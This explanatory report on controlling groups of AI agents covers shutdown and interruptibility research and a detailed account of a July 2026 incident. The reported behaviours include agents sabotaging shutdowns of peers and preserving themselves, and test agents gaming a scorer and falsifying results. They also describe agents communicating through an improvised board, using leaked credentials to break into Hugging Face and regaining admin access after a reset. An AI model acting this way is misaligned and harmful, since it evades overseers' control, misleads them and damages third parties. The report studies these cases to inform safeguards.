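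Real groups can differ from this model. If a few agents have most of the contacts, an operator who removes those agents first can break up the network much sooner. If the remaining agents make new contacts, removing 90% may not be enough to break it up. The model also leaves out what the agents do, so it can't show whether a connected group is harmful. A large one may be harmless, though two agents left in contact are enough for a price spiral.

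Closing a shared channel can be far more effective than stopping individual agents. Suppose 1,000 agents interact only through one message board. If the operator stops 900 of them, the other 100 can still reach one another, whereas closing the board cuts every link and doesn't require a complete list of the agents. Legitimate users would also lose the board, though, and the agents may find or build another channel, as agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

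Removing a participant can make matters worse. In the repeated pricing game, two sellers can sometimes sustain a monopoly price that three cannot, so switching off one of three competing sellers could make high prices possible. If a regulator switched off one of the two UCB sellers, the other would have no competitor and could keep its price high. Replacing the pricing algorithm or capping the price would be better.

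### What the other systems learn

Interrupting one agent can change how others behave later. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars that learn by trial and error. Adam's car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow closely because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose to the delays. Adam may then not dare to brake when there is snow on the road, even though his brake still works.

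Orseau and Armstrong had defined safe interruptibility for a single learner in 2016. Roughly, such an agent still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. This definition does not suit groups, because the best behaviour for one agent depends on the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require interruptions to leave the learning process unchanged. They set two conditions:

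- The agents must never stop trying every action in every situation, even as they become almost certain to obey an interruption.
- What an agent learns from a given experience must not depend on how likely the agents are to obey interruptions.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ),

where Q stands for the agents' estimates of how much reward each action will bring, s for the situation, a for the action and θ for the probability of obeying an interruption.

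Whether agents can meet this condition depends on what they observe. Suppose two robots earn 10 points if both lift a crate and nothing if only one tries. Robot A can also earn 6 points by moving small boxes alone. If robot B always lifts, A learns that lifting earns 10 points. Then an operator starts interrupting B half the time. If A sees only its own actions, lifting seems to earn 5 points on average, so A switches to the boxes. If A also sees what B does, it can learn that lifting earns 10 points when B lifts and 0 when B stands still. The interruptions then change how often A sees each case but not the values it learns for them.

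El Mhamdi and colleagues show that agents that observe everyone's actions can meet the definition if they explore enough and use a "neutral" learning rule, such as Q-learning, whose updates do not depend on interruptions. Agents that observe only their own actions also need a signal when someone interrupts another agent, so that they can discard the affected experiences. In the example, A would ignore every round in which the operator stopped B, and would again learn that lifting is worth 10.

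The exploration condition can require agents to keep acting at random for a long time. Under one suitable schedule, an agent explores at step t with probability c/log t, where c is now a constant of at most 1. With c at 1, the agent would still choose at random about 7% of the time after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect agents could explore less in practice.

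The theory assumes a limited number of situations that every agent can fully observe. It is most relevant to programs that keep learning from rewards, such as some pricing software. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn this way, but an agent built on it could store a note about an interruption and act on the note later. The signal is harder to provide between companies, because a firm may not want competitors to know when it has stopped an agent.

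El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". Khan's results suggest this was too optimistic for agents that act through many tools.

### Agents that interfere with a shutdown

An agent may also interfere directly when someone tries to shut down another agent. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, 23 September 2026) tested 17 models for this behaviour. According to Financial Express, sabotage occurred in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. It was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced the rate of sabotage but did not eliminate it.

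These were controlled experiments, so the rates do not predict how often agents would interfere in a company's own systems. The experiments also do not show that an agent could defeat a well-designed shutdown mechanism. The rates are averages over 17 models, and individual models can differ greatly.

Related experiments suggest that some models try to preserve themselves more often when another agent is present. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on decisions about shutdown. When the scenario included a peer, the rate at which GPT-4o tried to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. But the four models' behaviour ranged from overriding the shutdown to full compliance.

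*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes protected a peer from shutdown, in up to 99% of cases, although researchers had only told them about past interactions with the peer and had not asked them to protect it. Models did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones. Such experiments support the general finding of Knecht and co-authors but are not replications of it, since their scenarios and measures differ.

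Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' view that agents' apparent loyalty to each other may be a statistical imitation of human social behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks it is more likely that "models are just doing weird things".

Researchers have had a similar debate about tests with one agent. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concluded that the same test had too many confounding factors to be good evidence of a survival drive. For example, the model could be unsure which instruction took priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

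The same ambiguity could affect tests with several agents, because an agent might assume it needs its colleague to finish the job. Sabotage was less common after an explicit instruction, which is consistent with this, but ambiguity is unlikely to explain the sabotage that continued despite the instruction.

The motive matters less to an operator, since a disabled stop function is useless whether the agent disabled it out of confusion or to protect another agent. Clearer instructions help mainly with confusion, while denying agents any access to the shutdown controls helps in both cases. The results are also a reason not to leave shutdown decisions to an AI supervisor. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), many companies are beginning to use workflows with several agents, including some where one agent manages or assesses another. A company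 that uses an AI supervisor should make sure that a person can stop the other agents without the supervisor's help.

### Harm from the stop itself

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. If a provider stops a hosted model because one customer's agents are out of control, every other customer loses access to it too.

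A sudden stop can also leave work half done. For example, a sales agent might have charged a customer but not yet sent the order to the warehouse. If an operator is stopping several agents and stops a checking agent first, the agents it was checking may continue for a while without supervision, so it is usually safer to stop the agents that can spend money or change records before the ones that watch them.

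Some stops turn out to be unnecessary, as when Flux's owner took it down over an exchange that a user was prompting. OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts accepts some unnecessary stops. As Gulf News describes it, the company should pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. With this default, a dangerous system does not keep running just because staff cannot decide. But fast agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and every false alarm that staff cannot clear in time interrupts legitimate work.

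Companies can limit the damage by keeping a manual way to do essential work and by giving fewer tasks to agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, such as eliminating low-value processes.

### Preparing for a stop

Many of these difficulties are easier to deal with before an incident. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

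The NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, which limits the local and network resources they can communicate with. DIGIT reports that, for especially risky work, it considers a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance the most robust option. Otherwise, networks should block every connection the organisation has not specifically allowed, as SC Magazine UK explains. Each agent should also have its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials.

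The NCSC's advice also covers groups of agents. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Cutting those links can stop many agents at once, because an agent built on a language model cannot choose its next step without the model. It would not stop an ordinary program that an agent had already started, or cancel a payment order that the agent had already sent.

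Short-lived credentials can help an operator cut off agents that nobody can find. Suppose every credential lasts 15 minutes and agents renew them at different times. If the operator stops all renewals, each agent loses access within 15 minutes, and after seven or eight minutes on average. This includes forgotten agents, provided they have no other credentials and cannot issue new ones. But a fault in the renewal service would also stop legitimate agents.

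The NCSC had already recommended in May that organisations use temporary credentials and revoke extra access as soon as a task is complete. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it also says that an organisation should not yet deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain.

Operators also need to know that the controls work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The article requires the drill to be run while agents are working as a team.

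A good drill for the three payment agents would use test accounts and begin while some orders were on their way to the bank and a few new agents were already running. After giving the stop command, the company would try each agent's credentials, account for every order and wait to see whether anything restarted. It should check the bank's records as well as the agents' own reports, since an agent can report a stop that hasn't happened.

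One successful drill is weak evidence that a shutdown will work every time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed in one of ten grouped runs, for no known reason. If a stop fails 10% of the time, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The company should also repeat the drills after it adds an agent, a tool or a shared channel.

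Preparation works best when one organisation controls all the agents. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke. In a federation, members could agree on common drills and on who may revoke access for everyone. In an open environment, a company can prepare only its own side. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. A company that does this can withdraw from a harmful interaction, but the outside agents can continue it with one another.

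## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face attack show about the three tools?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all of these agents, held their records and could switch them off, so auditing, tracing and shutdown should have been easier than in most groups of AI systems. Two detailed reports came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), after six days at OpenAI's offices.

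### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

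OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, and on 8 July some began using it to leave messages. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get around the check.

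The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and in the afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

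The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

### What an audit could have found

Testing agents one at a time could have revealed much of what went wrong. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they weren't allowed to use. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. For example, one agent earned a reward for copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate.

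An auditor would have needed to test the agents under the right conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason, so short tests would have understated the risk. The surrounding software and instructions also mattered. In preliminary experiments, using the set-up OpenAI provides to customers could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A good result for the commercial product would therefore have been weak evidence of how the same model would behave in the research environment.

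The auditor could also have examined the test itself. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Dropping the impossible tasks would have removed a major reason to cheat, although agents may also cheat on tasks that are only difficult.

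The package store is a clearer case of a risk that separate audits could miss. Agents first used it as a message board in May, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any vulnerability. The store worked as a package store should, and an agent tested alone would have had nobody to write to. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to check which agents could write to the store and whether others could read what they wrote. Reaching the internet through the store, however, did require exploiting vulnerabilities, which a security audit of the store might have found.

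Together, the agents achieved some things that no agent could have achieved alone. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished its task and could take no further action, so a lone agent could never observe it and use what it learned. On the board, some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own tasks had finished. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to produce information for the group. A test would need at least two connected agents to show any of this behaviour.

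Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones, but they warn that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. It is also unclear whether breaking into Hugging Face required a group, since individual agents made the main technical discoveries. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same tasks and internet access with no other agents present. The outside investigators could not run this test because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model.

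### What the investigators could trace

The investigators had far more evidence than most people who have to explain a failure. They had a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and used this to reconstruct the order of events and identify the agents that coordinated the work. While it was active, one long-running coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

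The evidence was much less complete at first. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages and found that most of the relevant activity came from agents outside this set. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the set accounted for roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for use of the board and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it selected, some of which were already in the first set.

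To check the larger collection, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages to their authors. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They couldn't trace the remaining message, so the true share of untraceable messages could be as high as about 5%. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, so they estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents also communicated a little elsewhere, including through outside services.

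At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified results in places. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they also meant to mislead human investigators. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed more skilful ones, which would be harder to notice.

The times of individual actions were also missing, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they checked the method against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for the main sequence of events but less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first, especially where known times are sparse.

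No person could have read all the transcripts in six days, because many of them ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but doubted they would have detected it.

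The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the two aims often overlapped. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how the scorer works.

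A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them, but do not know which. They could not establish why some agents thought that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to break into. They also do not know what the agents did with the administrator access to OpenAI's package store that they obtained on 13 July.

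The records also don't show a decisive step. Without the agent that posted the credentials, there might have been no attack that day, but the credentials were public and another agent could have found them. Agents repeatedly had the same ideas independently. For instance, the founder of the main board did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier. The investigators had no access to the research model, so they could not use replays to test whether any one agent was necessary.

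### Limits on the outside investigation

The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only 7 to 13 July. The shorter period is closer to what they examined, since they saw only one transcript from before the 6 July reset. Their brief excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded.

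OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues say it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

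The investigators could test for themselves whether the transcripts covered the messages on the board, so these limits matter less for that finding. For the earlier warnings and the reset, readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not set out to verify it.

### What the reset changed

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to communicate. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

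Heavy use by the agents then made the package store crash late on 4 July. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the store, paused several evaluations and took it offline. OpenAI switched to a new store on 6 July, so the agents could no longer reach the board, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage. It also withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the routes that agents had used to gain control.

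OpenAI allowed the runs to restart on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again by a new route, and by about 16:00 UTC on 8 July they were leaving messages in the new store. They had lost their old messages and administrator accounts, but they still shared a store and had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and some of its agents had learned to use improvised channels.

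OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for its response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered when they approved these measures. They treated the incident as a break-in to the store. The reset was reasonable for that purpose and closed the routes they knew about, but it did not address the agents' reasons for communicating.

The second shutdown went much further. On 19 July, another alert led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs, and over the following days they also shut down the research model.

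| What sustained the behaviour | Reset of 5–6 July | Shutdown from 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | Erased from the working store | Staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages |
| Administrator access | Removed along with the old store | Staff removed 22 accounts created by agents and began rebuilding affected systems |
| The shared package store | Replaced, with tighter restrictions | Removed from the research environment |
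| Impossible tasks | Still in use | OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation |
| The research model's habits | Unchanged | OpenAI stopped the model and locked away its weights |

Finding every copy took time, even in one company. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using this family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still in light use.

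The activity also outlasted the agents that had led it. After the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity fell considerably, partly because the attack was not producing the information agents wanted about the scorer. Almost 24 hours later, the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package store and used them to regain administrator access. These later agents could continue the earlier agents' work without having exchanged any messages with them.

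OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents.

### Collective behaviour or a failure of isolation?

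One interpretation is that the attack was a collective act, which controls on individual systems could not have contained. The agents divided up work, passed it on when their runs ended and produced information that none could have obtained alone. The group also influenced its members. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

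On another view, the attack was an ordinary failure of isolation by one company. OpenAI gave thousands of agents access to a common store, set them impossible tasks, turned off safeguards and did not stop them after a warning. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's security advice also relies largely on established principles, such as separating systems and giving each one as little access as possible.

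The second interpretation is the more convincing explanation of why the attack was possible. Keeping the agents apart would have prevented the message board, and no new theory of collective behaviour was needed to see that they shared a store. The agents were not harmless individually either. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the model's own aims and conduct) as of security.

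The first interpretation better explains the scale of the attack and why the reset failed. One agent's discovery could bring in hundreds of other agents within hours, and new agents rebuilt the channel after OpenAI erased it. The two interpretations are compatible because the behaviour was collective and one company controlled the conditions that made it possible. OpenAI could remove the shared store, withdraw the tasks and stop the model, which no single company could have done in an open environment.

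## Can rules and controls act on the interaction itself?

OpenAI could remove the package store because the company owned it. A stock exchange doesn't own the programs that trade on it, so it has to control the venue where they trade. Exchanges and their regulators set rules about who may trade, what traders must record and how far a price may move before trading pauses. An opinion essay in Social Europe argues that AI governance should follow finance in shifting its focus from the safety of components to the resilience of the whole system. It compares a compliant agent that adds to dangerous collective behaviour to a solvent bank that adds to financial instability. Finance has the longest record of system-wide controls, with mixed results.

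### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close. It recovered much of the loss within half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The agencies themselves took no position on its findings.

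At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Under this rule, the program sold faster whenever others traded more, even if that trading added no real demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At a rate of 9%, the program would respond to 27,000 contracts traded in one minute by selling 2,430 in the next.

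By 2:45:28, the number of E-minis that traders were offering to buy had fallen to less than 1% of its level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only venue for E-minis, then automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to rise, but many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

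### Who caused the crash?

The press identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The company objected that it was one of about 250 firms trading at the time and that its order made up about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

The daily figure understates the order's role. By 2:45 the company had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all sellers who were reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, had sold about 80,000. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the company's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. The order therefore contributed to the fall but doesn't explain it alone, as most buyers had left the market.

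*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines the role of high-frequency traders using records that identify every account trading E-minis on the day of the crash and the three days before. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, it classifies the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change when the price fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a gap of about 30,000 between long-term sellers and buyers. Shortly before the trading pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

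In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. An auditor who had watched these traders on the three previous days would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. However, because holdings and prices affect each other, Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claims from the way the two moved together.

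Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the large seller's trades. The broker Themis Trading quotes Menkveld as suggesting that no single agent caused the crash and that it "really is the product of agent interaction". "Agent" here means any trader, human or automated.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On the day of the crash, his program had placed sell orders worth up to about $200 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle what caused the crash. He had switched the program off by 2:40, just before the steepest fall, though its orders could have weakened the market earlier in the day. Eric Aldrich and other economists concluded in 2016 that the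 large sale in an already fragile market was the more likely explanation. They warned regulators against treating action on spoofing as a substitute for changing how markets work.

WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, which appeared almost six years after the event, describes the cause as still unknown.

### A pause without a culprit

CME's safeguard, called Stop Logic, did not depend on any of these explanations. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another. Stop Logic halted trading when such a cascade would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points. During the five-second halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. An auction then set a new opening price.

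Less than three weeks after the crash, the CFTC and SEC (2010) wrote in presentation slides, "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality". Their staff did not publish the full report until 30 September. While still investigating, the SEC worked with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares.

The episode shows that a venue can stop a harmful interaction without establishing who caused it. It is weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because there was no comparable market without a pause and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short if major news was moving the market.

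The pause also covered only one product. The fall was too small to trigger the existing rule for halting the whole share market.

### When traders expect the halt

China's experience shows how a trading halt can make selling worse. On 1 January 2016, the country's securities regulator introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. The index fell far enough to trigger both on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

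The likely mechanism is known as the magnet effect. Suppose an investor wants to sell and expects to gain g by waiting for a better price, provided the market stays open. If it closes first, being unable to sell will cost her L. If she puts the probability of a closure at q, she does better to sell now when

qL > (1 − q)g, or q > g / (g + L).

If g is 1% of her investment and L is 4%, she sells once she thinks the chance of a closure, q, is above 20%. Without a halt rule, q is zero and she waits. Her sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises q for everyone else and may lead them to sell too. Together, these sales can cause the closure that investors were trying to avoid, even though each sale was sensible on its own.

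The Chinese limits made this especially likely because, after the first pause, a further fall of just two percentage points would close the market. Since 2013, the US limits have been 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last ends trading for the day. In March 2020, US shares hit the 7% limit on four days, and each time trading resumed and the fall stayed below 13%.

The Chinese case has other possible explanations. Investors were worried about a weaker currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Share prices also fell much further that month after the rule was removed. The magnet effect probably sped up the selling on the days in question, but it can't explain the whole decline.

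Software agents could respond to an expected halt in the same way, and faster. An agent that can read a platform's pause rule might rush through purchases just before the limit. For pauses that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions so that agents cannot game them. Secrecy makes it harder to aim for an exact limit, but agents can still estimate it from earlier pauses.

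### The cost of a complete record

A single measurement, such as a price, is enough to trigger a pause, but finding out afterwards what happened takes much more information. In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options across all venues and links each one to the customer.

The SEC did not approve a detailed plan until 2016. The first contractor missed its deadline, and the exchanges replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, a decade after the crash, and the last major reporting requirements took effect in 2024. The system's 2024 operating budget was about $250 million, compared with early estimates of at most $55 million.

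Investigators can now follow an order from one exchange to another without collecting separate records from each. But brokers have until the next morning to report, so the system can't help stop a crash in progress. It also leaves out futures, the market where the 2010 sell-off began.

### Identities and shared records for agents

The Gradient Institute's report matches controls to its three governance tiers. Reid and colleagues offer them as options for organisations to weigh against cost and risk. Most of these controls have a track record only in related fields, such as finance or computer security, and few have been tested with large groups of agents.

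Identity comes first because other controls rely on it. Within one company, the existing system for managing staff access can give each running agent its own identity and link it to a responsible owner. A federation needs a shared service that lets any member check whose agent it is dealing with. On the open web, an agent can carry a signed credential, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials.

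One early commercial example is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This shows that identification is practical within a payment network, where every party has already agreed to common rules.

Without reliable identities, one participant can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. A reputation system that counted each agent as an independent reviewer could be badly wrong. One remedy is to allow each person a single root credential, but verifying people's identities is expensive and intrusive.

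Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that made encrypted websites common by issuing free certificates automatically. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult unless someone keeps in touch with everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but don't suit agents that run for months.

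Each member of a federation would keep message records by signing an account of what its own agents did and adding it to a shared tamper-evident log. The signature commits the member to its account but does not prove that the account is true. If two members record the same message differently, an investigator at least knows which message to examine. In an open environment, an organisation can keep its own records and share incident reports, but it cannot make strangers do the same.

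Neither control prevents emergent harm directly. Everyone knew which sellers had listed the book about flies, and Amazon displayed every price.

### Limits on shared channels

A platform can restrict what passes between agents and how quickly. It can require a fixed message format, block unapproved channels or ration a shared resource. A risk assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the site. One defence is to have outside text paraphrased by an agent that cannot take actions before other agents see it. This can disrupt the spread of planted instructions, but it will not catch them all.

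AI agents that share a resource may need a common limit on its use. In a simulation called GovSim, Piatti and co-authors had language-model agents manage a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint won't solve this, because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. They recommend that the shared platform enforce prices, quotas or rationing. The evidence for such remedies comes mainly from human communities, which have kept shared resources going with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

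Delays are another option. If Amazon had allowed each bookseller to change its price only once a week, the rise from $100 to $1 million would have taken about nine months instead of less than six weeks. The spiral would have continued, so a delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in the extra time.

A badly designed delay could even cause trouble. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer, drive up its price and then all switch again. If a platform released 1,000 agents' decisions at the same moment each day, it would create this rush. Spreading the decisions randomly over 24 hours would mean about 42 switches an hour and give prices time to adjust.

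### Monitoring and pausing a platform

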